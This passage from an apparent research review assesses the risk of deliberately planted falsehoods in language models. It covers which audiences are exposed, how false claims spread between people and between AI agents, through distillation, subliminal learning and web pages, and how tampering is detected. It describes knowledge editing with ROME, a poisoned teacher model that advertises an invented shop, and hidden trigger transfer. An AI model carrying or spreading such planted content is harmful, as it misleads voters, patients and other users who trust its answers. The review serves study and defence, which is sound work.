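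The second possibility is more likely for obscure facts. A person who comes to believe the Moon landings were a hoax will hear the truth repeatedly, but someone who gets a false answer about how two uncommon medicines interact may never see the correct one. If they ask the tampered model again, it will repeat the mistake. Researchers could test this safely by telling people an invented, harmless fact, such as the founding date of a fictional town, and asking some of them about it after a week and others after several months.

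How long a false belief lasts matters less when the user acts on it at once. A voter who arrives after the polls have closed can't vote, even if they learn the right time that evening, and a patient may take a dangerous combination of drugs within minutes of reading the answer.

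## Which audiences are most exposed

How exposed a person is depends on how likely they are to get a false answer, how likely they are to accept it, and how much harm follows if they do. The harm depends on their situation, since a wrong closing time for a polling station doesn't hurt someone who has already voted. These factors don't always go together. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day has many chances to get a false answer but may be good at spotting one, while someone who asks a single question about a drug has only one chance but could end up in hospital if they act on a false answer.

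### How many people a falsehood might mislead

The number of people a tampered model misleads is roughly its number of users multiplied by the share who ask about the topic, the rate of false answers, and the share who accept answers without checking.

Suppose a tampered model has 100,000 users, and 2% of them ask about the chosen topic. If 70% of those who ask get the false answer and half of those who get it accept it, the model misleads 100,000 × 2% × 70% × 50% = 700 people. A service with 10 million users would mislead more people, 3,500, even if only 0.1% of them asked, assuming the same rates of false answers and acceptance.

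These inputs are illustrative, but researchers have measured close equivalents of some of them. A large operator knows how many users it has, but perhaps nobody knows how many people use products built on an altered copy of an open-weight model.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask chatbots about a subject. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. Most of the 8% wanted to know about candidates or issues, so the share who asked when a particular polling station closes must be much smaller.

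Other surveys found more use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In an American survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five people said they had used AI to look up election information. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results has used AI, but may not say they asked a chatbot.

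The 70% rate of false answers matches one of Chen and colleagues' results for common falsehoods in Llama3-8b. Several of their rates for specialist falsehoods were below 20%. A 10% rate would lower the estimate from 700 people to 100.

The share of people who accept a false answer varies just as widely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. They resisted 92% of the model's incorrect recommendations when no cited source supported them, but only 35% when one did, so looking at a source doesn't always protect the reader. These figures imply acceptance rates of about 8% and 65%, which would change the 700 to 112 or 910. The doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so the errors they rated as supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

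Most experiments on whether people accept a model's answers prevented them from checking elsewhere, so the share who accept an answer without checking in everyday use is still a guess. Any estimate also has to be for the people who ask about a subject, because they probably know less about it than other users and may accept a false answer more readily.

### Who is easiest to persuade

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), another version of their paper on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predict how much a model can change someone's belief. They pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had argued as instructed and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many personal characteristics for those associated with larger or smaller effects.

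The method estimates each person's "swing". If hearing the case for a theory would raise someone's belief by 12 points and hearing the case against would lower it by 10, their swing is 22. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable.

Trust in AI and frequency of AI use were the personal characteristics that best predicted the size of the swing. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in frequency of use. It was also slightly smaller, by 1.6 points, among more educated people. Age, race, religiosity and political views showed no reliable link.

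These results don't support the common assumption that older or strongly partisan people are the easiest to mislead. Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots also moved both Democrats and Republicans away from their own party's position. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young American adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, so young people may be warier of AI in general. But people who worry about AI's effects can still believe what a chatbot tells them about a medicine.

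The swing measures how easily a model can move someone in either direction, not just how easily it can mislead them. Women had a larger swing than men, for example, mainly because they responded more when the model argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues found no clear difference between women and men when the model argued for it.

The sample also limits what the study can show about partisans, because it included only people who were unsure about the theory they discussed. Participants' average age was about 59 in the first two experiments, so older people were well represented, but there were no children. Between 74% and 88% of participants were white, so the test for differences by race is fairly weak.

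Trust and frequent use probably often go together, but they had opposite effects. Someone who trusts AI but rarely uses it would be the easiest to persuade. A frequent user may still be more exposed overall. If one answer in 1,000 is false, someone who asks 300 questions a month can expect 3.6 false answers a year, while someone who asks five can expect 0.06. A modest resistance to persuasion would not offset that difference.

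### Patients and clinicians

When a clinician accepts a model's false answer, the patient suffers the harm and may not know that the clinician used a model. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Han and colleagues suggest that clinicians short of time may miss subtle differences between a model's answer and official guidelines. This is plausible, but they present it as a scenario and have no data on how clinicians behave.

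The evidence on experience is better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

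| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A tampered model would make far fewer deliberate errors than 12 in 40, so its users would have less reason to become suspicious. However, the suggestions were category labels rather than a chatbot's written answers, and the experiment did not test the effect of time pressure.

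*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its normal level. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a language model when it was wrong.

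Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish them, so there was no sign that physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But nobody had planted errors in this chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

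Patients who ask a chatbot directly have less knowledge to check its answers against, and their existing beliefs may affect those answers. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models became markedly less accurate at diagnosis when a simulated patient expressed biased beliefs. The study did not measure how likely real patients are to accept a wrong answer.

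### Voters before an election

For voters, a correction that comes after election day is too late. Several organisations tested chatbots before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and found many ordinary errors but no evidence of tampering.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. A similar study by Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, covered seven chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported it for NPR, the American public broadcaster, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots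 to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county.

An earlier study, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found no factual errors in its latest round, while another, by Forum AI, found errors in over a third of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Source | What the test covered | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
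|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February 2026 | Common voter questions in three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Election questions in a wider test on the news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting procedures in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
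| Bot Mutiny, same answers | Voting logistics | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guides for particular addresses | The wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named one |

The 0% error rate is only partly reassuring. Google returned only a list of links in more than 79 of the 402 responses, which left little room for factual errors. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, but this did not count as an error. Even so, the same organisation had found error rates of 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT a few months earlier, so accuracy on basic questions may have improved.

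The Washington Post's figures are easy to misread in the other direction. They show that 48% of the guides named no district and about 11% (22% of the remaining 52%) named the wrong one, but *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) ran under a line about a "nearly 48-percent error rate". A voter who gets no district may turn to another source, but a wrong district gives them the wrong candidates to consider.

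Many errors came from rules that had changed. Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that officials could not verify, but five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old limit of five business days. A voter who relied on that answer could have been two days late. The researchers had chosen states with recent changes and disputes, and asked each question only once, so their 12% is not a national average.

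They also write that the mix of citations shows no evidence of successful training-data manipulation, but citations show only what a chatbot looked up, not what it learned in training. The errors are better evidence, because several companies' models gave the same outdated rules, which suggests old web pages more than an attack. If someone did plant a false deadline, though, investigators could easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

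A small website can cause such an error. Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT had put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing myvotega.com, a site with a lot of AI-generated content. Its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised and corrected the page. He had not meant to mislead anyone, but an attacker could publish a similar page on purpose.

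Partisan publishers may already benefit from this. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots cited partisan sites posing as local news in 48.2% of answers. Only one answer in 168 identified the source as partisan. NewsGuard based its questions on those sites' recent coverage, so ordinary voters would probably see such citations less often.

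Chatbots did better with widely known falsehoods. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, the models refuted 91% of the claims in English and affirmed about 1%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. A voter may therefore be more exposed to a false claim about a local deadline than to a famous conspiracy theory about voting machines.

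If everyone in Pew's 8% had asked one question about voting logistics, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about one American adult in 200 would have received such an answer. The real figure could be lower, because most people in that 8% asked about candidates or issues. It could also be higher, because some people ask many questions and others read AI summaries in search results. None of the reviews measured how many voters accepted a wrong answer or missed a chance to vote because of one.

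### People who ask in other languages

A chatbot has less material for correcting falsehoods when few reliable sources exist in the user's language. The best figures on voting information are for Spanish, in which de la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Outdated or inaccurate answers were also more common in Spanish (18%, compared with 12% in English), but most of the gap came from missing details. When asked in Spanish whether people in a particular state could vote by mail, the models gave a full and accurate answer only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English.

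The gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false claim, as the models refuted 89% of these claims in Spanish. But one in six Spanish answers to such questions had no links to sources, compared with about 3% in English, so Spanish speakers had less to check the answers against.

Spanish has a lot of online text, and the chatbots cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, so the test can't show what happens in a language with few reliable sources. The researchers infer that other languages probably have similar gaps, but they did not test any. CivilNet asked questions in Armenian, but most of the bad answers to its neutral questions concerned one story about artists. The claim that speakers of smaller languages are more exposed is reasonable, but for most of those languages there is little data to support it.

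### Students and children

Students often ask about subjects they have only begun to learn, so false answers are harder for them to recognise. But much of the concern about them rests on opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about less experienced learners accepting answers too early come from viewpoint and survey papers. The higher rate of false agreement among junior medical trainees is firmer evidence, though these trainees are adults with professional training.

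Jones and colleagues found that both university students and the decision-makers they recruited online readily adopted a chatbot's answers. Whether people already know the answer may therefore matter more than whether they are students.

The evidence that children are especially exposed is even weaker. The school in the PoisonGPT demonstration was imaginary and the persuasion experiments tested adults, so neither measured how often children believe a planted falsehood. Children may well trust a chatbot more because they know less, or accept its answers because a teacher told them to use it, but these are guesses.

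### Users of apps built on unknown models

Someone who uses a health app usually can't tell which model it runs. Han and colleagues warn that a falsehood planted in a base model could pass into chatbots that healthcare providers later build on it, though they have no example of this happening to real users. There seems to be no public count of products that run altered copies of a model.

These users are vulnerable in principle because they depend on a developer's checks that they can't see. They may also get less help from outside testers, since the voter reviews covered well-known chatbots, not the thousands of small products that might use a downloaded model. But none of this shows that their apps give more planted answers than the large services. The harm probably depends more on the app's subject than on its size, because a false dosage in a health app is dangerous even if the app has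 only a few hundred users.

### People a stereotype is about

A planted bias can harm people who never use the model, but the estimate above counts only users. In hiring, the relevant number is how many applicants those users judge.

In an invented example, 50 recruiters use a tampered assistant to screen 400 applicants a year each. Of these 20,000 applicants, 2,000 (10%) belong to the group that the assistant stereotypes. If 5% of that group lose an interview because of the assistant's advice, it harms 100 people, twice the number of recruiters using it. The share of real decisions that such advice would change is unknown, because Wilson and colleagues only simulated hiring decisions.

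The applicants can't protect themselves by distrusting AI or checking its answers, because they normally never see the recommendation. Members of the group who use the model also risk reading the stereotype about themselves. Wilson et al. and Glickman and Sharot measured how biased output affected the people making judgements, but not how it affected members of the group who read it.

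## How false answers spread beyond the first user

A planted falsehood spreads beyond the tampered model's users only if someone repeats it or another AI system picks it up from a conversation, a training set or a web page.

### A private answer and a public post

False claims spread from person to person more slowly through a chatbot than through social media. When a false claim about a vaccine appears in a social media post, the author's followers see it, the platform may show it to strangers, and any reader can share it with one click. The same claim in a chatbot's answer has one reader, and it reaches a second person only if the first repeats it or the second asks about the same subject.

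False answers in private chats also take longer to correct. A doctor who sees a false health claim in a public post can reply, and later readers will see the reply. Fact-checkers can search for the claim, and the platform can label or delete the post. Nobody outside the company can search private chats, so a fact-checker has to suspect a particular falsehood and ask the chatbot about it. Grok's remarks about "white genocide" came to light quickly partly because the chatbot had posted them in public. When someone repeats a chatbot's answer without saying where it came from, the listener doesn't know which source to doubt.

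The delay may do more harm than the slow retelling prevents. Let M be the number of people the model misleads directly, and r the average number of others whom each misled person convinces. If r is below 1 and stays the same at every step, the total is

M + Mr + Mr² + … = M / (1 − r).

Suppose a tampered model misleads 80 people in a month, and each person who believes the falsehood convinces 0.2 others on average. The total is 80 / (1 − 0.2) = 100, so retelling adds only 20 people. If nobody notices the falsehood for six months, the model misleads 480 people directly and 600 in all. When a post is popular, each believer may convince more than one other person for a while. The formula then no longer applies and the claim spreads much faster, but many more people are also in a position to object to it.

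### What people would post

Costello and colleagues measured how willing people were to pass on a claim in the fourth of their experiments on conspiracy theories. Before and after the conversation, the 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it publicly, from 0 to 100. The researchers used five AI models to classify which side each post took. They counted a person as willing to post in favour of the theory if the post supported it and the rating was above 50.

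Conversations that argued against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Conversations meant to promote the theory had much less effect on willingness to post, even where they greatly increased belief in it.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (0 to 100) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
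|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases was statistically significant on its own, though those for Claude and Grok came close. With roughly 160 people for each combination of model and instruction, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, which explains the last row and distorts the overall comparison. Across all conversations, the corrective effect on posting was 28 times as large as the misleading one. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three. The second ratio is more relevant to a tampered model, which would not refuse.

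Belief moved about as far in one direction as in the other, so it doesn't seem to explain the gap. People became less willing to share a theory after hearing the case against it, even when they believed it as much as before. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation.

That caution may not extend to most planted falsehoods. Someone who posts that the CIA killed Kennedy knows that others will find the claim odd, but a wrong closing time for a polling station sounds like ordinary, helpful information. The experiment covered only conspiracy theories, so it can't show how readily people would share more mundane falsehoods.

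The posts were also mock posts, because the researchers did not want to put conspiracy theories online. They cite earlier work in which people's stated intentions to share predicted their real behaviour on social media reasonably well. But a person who would never post a claim may still mention it to a friend or copy it into a report at work. Lawyers have passed a chatbot's errors on to judges this way, by filing briefs with precedents the chatbot had invented. Nobody had planted those errors, but a planted error could spread the same way.

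### From one AI agent to another

Companies increasingly connect models so that the models can exchange messages and divide up work. Models used this way are called agents. If someone plants a falsehood in one agent, the others may repeat it to their own users.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with five agents in a simulated chat room, described in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. They trained one agent to support its answers with plenty of evidence, real or invented. They then used the editing method ROME to plant a false fact, such as that a man who died of tuberculosis had died of stomach cancer. They gave all five agents harmless instructions to discuss that fact.

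After three rounds, the four untampered agents gave the planted answer 22% to 51% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. When the falsehood was insulting or inflammatory, such as a claim that the man had died of a drug overdose, they gave it 10% to 18% of the time. The persuasion training had a much larger effect in some models than in others, raising the rate from 23% to 42% in Vicuna but only from 47% to 51% in Gemma.

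The other agents also appeared to talk the edited Vicuna agent out of the falsehood. It gave the planted answer 99% of the time on its own but 63% of the time in the chat room. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that edited facts are often shallow. The untampered agents gave the planted answer less often in a group of ten (29%) than in a group of two (46%).

Ju and colleagues also let untampered agents look up the stored chat transcripts later, without the original conversation in front of them. These agents still gave the planted answer to between 19% and 51% of questions about the ordinary falsehoods, even though the tampered agent was no longer present. But the models were small and are now old, and the researchers had told the agents to discuss the fact that the attacker had changed, which might never come up in a real workplace.

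*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three larger models that answered questions together after one or more of them had read a false passage. No agent had altered weights or instructions to deceive. The researchers compared each discussion with a majority vote among three copies that did not communicate. With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 to 12 percentage points when the agents decided by voting. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion usually helped.

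Misinformed agents disagreed with their partners in 50% to 93% of pairings, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents, so they had more chances to win someone over. But when a misinformed agent disagreed with an uninformed one, the uninformed agent switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary false text would probably do less damage.

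Speaking order mattered in both studies. Becker and colleagues' misinformed agent had the most influence when it spoke last. But with two of the three models in Ju and colleagues' chat room, the tampered agent was less effective when it spoke last than when it spoke first.

### From one model to another through training data

Developers often train a small model (the student) to imitate the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. If the teacher's answers contain a planted falsehood, the student can learn it from them.

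In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned "teacher" model passes its bias on to a "student" model trained on its answers. They put 25 poisoned examples among the 10,000 used to fine-tune the teacher, so that it would advertise an invented shop called Gibble when summarising product reviews. The teacher did so in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned Gibble in other tasks.

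Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification, but the results varied more across the three runs than between teacher and student. They have stronger evidence from a second attack, in which 50 poisoned examples covered many kinds of task. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. A developer who distils a tampered model may therefore get a new model whose slant appears in more places than the original's did.

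Someone who reads the teacher's answers could at least see the name Gibble, but in subliminal learning the training text shows no sign of what it passes on. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on these lists then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

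This probably happens because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to copy those numbers would then take on some of the same internal change. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) observed such a change in their student models, at about the same layers where they had altered the teacher.

This explains the main condition, that teacher and student normally have to come from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a phrase and then had it answer unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27% to as much as 60%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it could learn the task well from direct examples.

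Models can also pick up a preference from text other than numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal could pass on that preference to a model trained on them, even when the paraphrased text contradicted it. Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and leaves most weights unchanged, but Morgulis and Hewitt also produced it by training all the weights.

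More complicated behaviour can also pass this way, though weakly. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers did so 95.5% of the time. Students trained on their number lists did so 23.5% of the time and never switched to French for men's names. To get this result from 90,000 lists, the researchers had to give the students the teacher's probabilities for each next number. With the numbers alone, a student needed millions of lists and reached 17% at best. The researchers did not establish whether this matters for models trained on the large, varied datasets that companies use.

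Checking a suspicious dataset on its own may not reveal the problem. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this dataset contained the name Michael, yet the student never answered in German. When the researchers mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones that did not mention Michael, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts with his name. The clean lists seem to have taught the student to treat the name as the cue for German.

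None of these traits is a false claim about the world. Morgulis and Hewitt came closest to testing one, with eight target phrases that included "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". When they gave the teacher a phrase as an instruction, as in the owl experiment, the transfer failed. When they instead altered the teacher's internal numbers to favour the phrase, students trained on its number lists gave the phrase a higher but still low probability. So the hidden signal can tilt a model slightly towards a specific falsehood, but the effect is far from enough to make a chatbot state that falsehood to its users.

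A planted falsehood is more likely to spread through visible answers. A teacher model that states the falsehood outright can teach it to a student from any model family, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a weak side effect.

### From the web to an answer and back

Published answers could also carry a falsehood from one model to another. For example, a user might ask a tampered chatbot about a medicine and post its false answer on a website. A second chatbot might then find the page through a search engine, or a developer might collect it for training. If another user publishes the second chatbot's answer, two pages make the same claim and look like independent sources.

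Researchers and journalists have documented chatbots repeating made-up claims from web pages. State-linked networks rely on this when they publish false material online, but a joke can have the same effect. In June 2026, the AI assistant of the search engine DuckDuckGo told people who asked whether Donald Trump was dead that he had died of rabies on 7 June. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the story came from a Reddit community that posts nonsense to mislead AI systems and had about 46,000 followers by August.

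One of the Reddit posts said that the vice president, "aged 205", had infected Trump by biting him, after the health secretary promised that the bite would give him superpowers. Readers would have recognised the post as a joke, and Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts clearly satirical. DuckDuckGo's assistant repeated the death, the date and the disease but left out the absurd details, which shows that a summary can be more misleading than its source.

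The false answer is more likely to have come from retrieval than from training, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the story. Tom's Guide published *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* on 26 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which left little time to train and release a new model. By August the answer appeared to have been fixed. The number of people who saw it is unknown, and most of them could have checked it against any news site within seconds.

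*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 investigation in China into paid services that posted large numbers of articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband as a top choice.

In both cases the false pages were written to deceive AI systems, and neither began with a chatbot's answer. The Georgia voting website that misled ChatGPT about a congressional district is closer to an example of one model repeating another's error, because much of its content was AI-generated. But the Washington Post's account doesn't establish that a model, rather than the site's owner, made that mistake.

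Yu and colleagues simulated the entire loop with six agents that exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small artificial web for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to promote a false claim and publish articles supporting it. The other five had no such instructions, but whenever one accepted the claim, it published its own supporting article, which the others could then find.

The researchers used 540 claims about invented things. When they asked the models about a claim directly, with no messages or search results, the models accepted it at most 9% of the time. By the end of the simulation, acceptance among the five honest agents ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average acceptance of the ten models at 35%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 40% and GPT-5.5 at 50%. Qwen3-32B accepted 94.5%.

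Removing the source of a false claim did little to reduce its acceptance. In a test with two small models, the researchers silenced the dishonest agent halfway through but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28%. Outside a test, few corrections could reach everyone who had picked up a false claim from a private chat.

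The simulation is weaker evidence for the loop than it first appears, because acceptance stayed high even when the honest agents published nothing. The dishonest agent's own articles were enough. The artificial web also had no pages mentioning the invented things until the dishonest agent wrote about them, so each search returned either irrelevant background or support for the claim, as in the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe. On the real web, a false claim about a well-known vaccine would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

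The links in the chain rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Link | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| A user passes a false answer to other people | Legal briefs with invented precedents | Real cases, but of ordinary errors |
| A misleading chat leads to public posts | Costello and colleagues | Experiment with mock posts; small, uncertain effect |
| An agent passes a planted falsehood to other agents | Ju and colleagues | Simulation |
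| A student model learns a slant from a teacher's visible answers | Chaudhari and colleagues | Laboratory models |
| A specific false fact passes through unrelated text | Morgulis and Hewitt | Slightly higher probability in laboratory models |
| An invented web page becomes a chatbot's answer | AdNews | Real case in a live service |
| A chatbot's false answer becomes another chatbot's source | Yu and colleagues | Simulation; the Georgia website is a possible real case |
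| A tampered model's published answers change a later model's weights | Inference from the distillation experiments | Conjecture |

Documenting the full loop outside a simulation would require a dated copy of the tampered model's answer, the page where someone published it, and a later answer from another chatbot that cites the page. The claim would also have to be new, so that the second chatbot could not have found it elsewhere.

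## What detects planted content and what protects users

A developer who builds a product on a downloaded model can test the model, inspect its weights, check its origin and screen its answers. Users can rarely do any of this, but warnings and labels may help them judge what they read.

### Why general tests miss a planted claim

PoisonGPT and the original model scored nearly the same on Huynh and Hardouin's test of hateful language. For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant five falsehoods in Llama3-8b, one at a time, and averaged the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They did the same with edits that corrected the model's mistakes.

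| Test | Type of question | Unedited | After a planted falsehood | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on general knowledge | 62.4% | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions | 35.8% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% |

The BoolQ score fell by 1.3 points after a planted falsehood and by 2.5 points after a harmless correction, so a tester can't treat a small drop as a sign of tampering.

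Like the test of hateful language, these tests did not cover the planted topics. Even when a test does cover them, a false answer can be hard to detect in the average score. If one question in 500 is about vaccines, getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.9 points among the five tampered models' BoolQ scores.

The GSM8K score of 99.6% is doubtful because it is far above the one Meta published for this model. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports the same figure for a version of Llama3-8b, so both teams may have used the same faulty scoring method. If that method accepts almost any answer, it could not have detected damage to the model's reasoning. The other three tests don't have this problem.

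Han and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and found no change after their medical edits. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A lower result means better predictions. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a text of 10,000 tokens, and an edit cuts the probability of one correct token from 0.9 to 0.001. The perplexity rises only to about 10.007, although the model now gets that fact wrong almost every time.

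A hospital could write a few hundred questions about maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, ask the model each one in several wordings, and compare the answers with official guidance. An attacker could still plant false information about a drug the questions don't cover. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that test scores alone can't be a primary sign of safety.

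### Looking for edits inside a model

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced a classifier that judges whether a model's answer comes from an edit. The researchers tested it on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, both now very old. They gave each edited model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded the internal numbers in its last layer and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens for each prompt. They trained the classifier on these data for 126 facts, half of them edited.

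The classifier can work because some edits make a model unusually confident in the planted answer. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts it catches with the share of flagged facts that were really edited. On unedited models, it scored about 46% to 50%.

| Editing method | How it changes the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Locates a fact and rewrites one layer | 91–98% |
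| MEMIT | Does the same for many facts across several layers | 74–89% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to calculate the changes | 54–81% |
| MALMEN | Does the same for many facts at once | 62–76% |

A classifier trained on edits to the original model also worked on a fine-tuned version of that model. A developer who suspects that a re-uploaded copy has been tampered with could therefore make their own edits to the original, train a classifier on them and apply it to the copy.

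The classifier's main limitation is that it can't list what an attacker has changed, so it can catch a planted fact only if someone checks that fact. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 facts, one of which is planted. Even in the best case, ROME edits in GPT-J, the published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. The tester would have to go through about 140 false alarms to find the planted fact, which is still much less work than checking all 10,000 by hand.

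The tester also has to know which editing method the attacker used. In 2026, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* still found that such detectors do not work well on editing methods they were not trained on. The 2024 study also left out falsehoods planted by fine-tuning, which were among the hardest to argue the model out of in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. People also edit models to correct mistakes, so detecting an edit doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

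Newer research tries to avoid guessing the fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to recover the planted answer, such as "microchips", from the edited weights alone, and then restore the model's old answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) identifies a small set of weights that maintains edits across many facts. A defender who knew those weights might be able to cancel an edit without knowing what was planted.

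An operator may want to keep some edits, such as corrections of outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to undo chosen edits and leave the rest, tested on five models with up to 8 billion weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a trained prompt to bring back the original answer. This can work only if the model still contains the old fact.

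All this matters most when the original model is unavailable. The school in the PoisonGPT scenario could have replaced its copy with EleutherAI's free original.

### Auditing a model for a hidden slant

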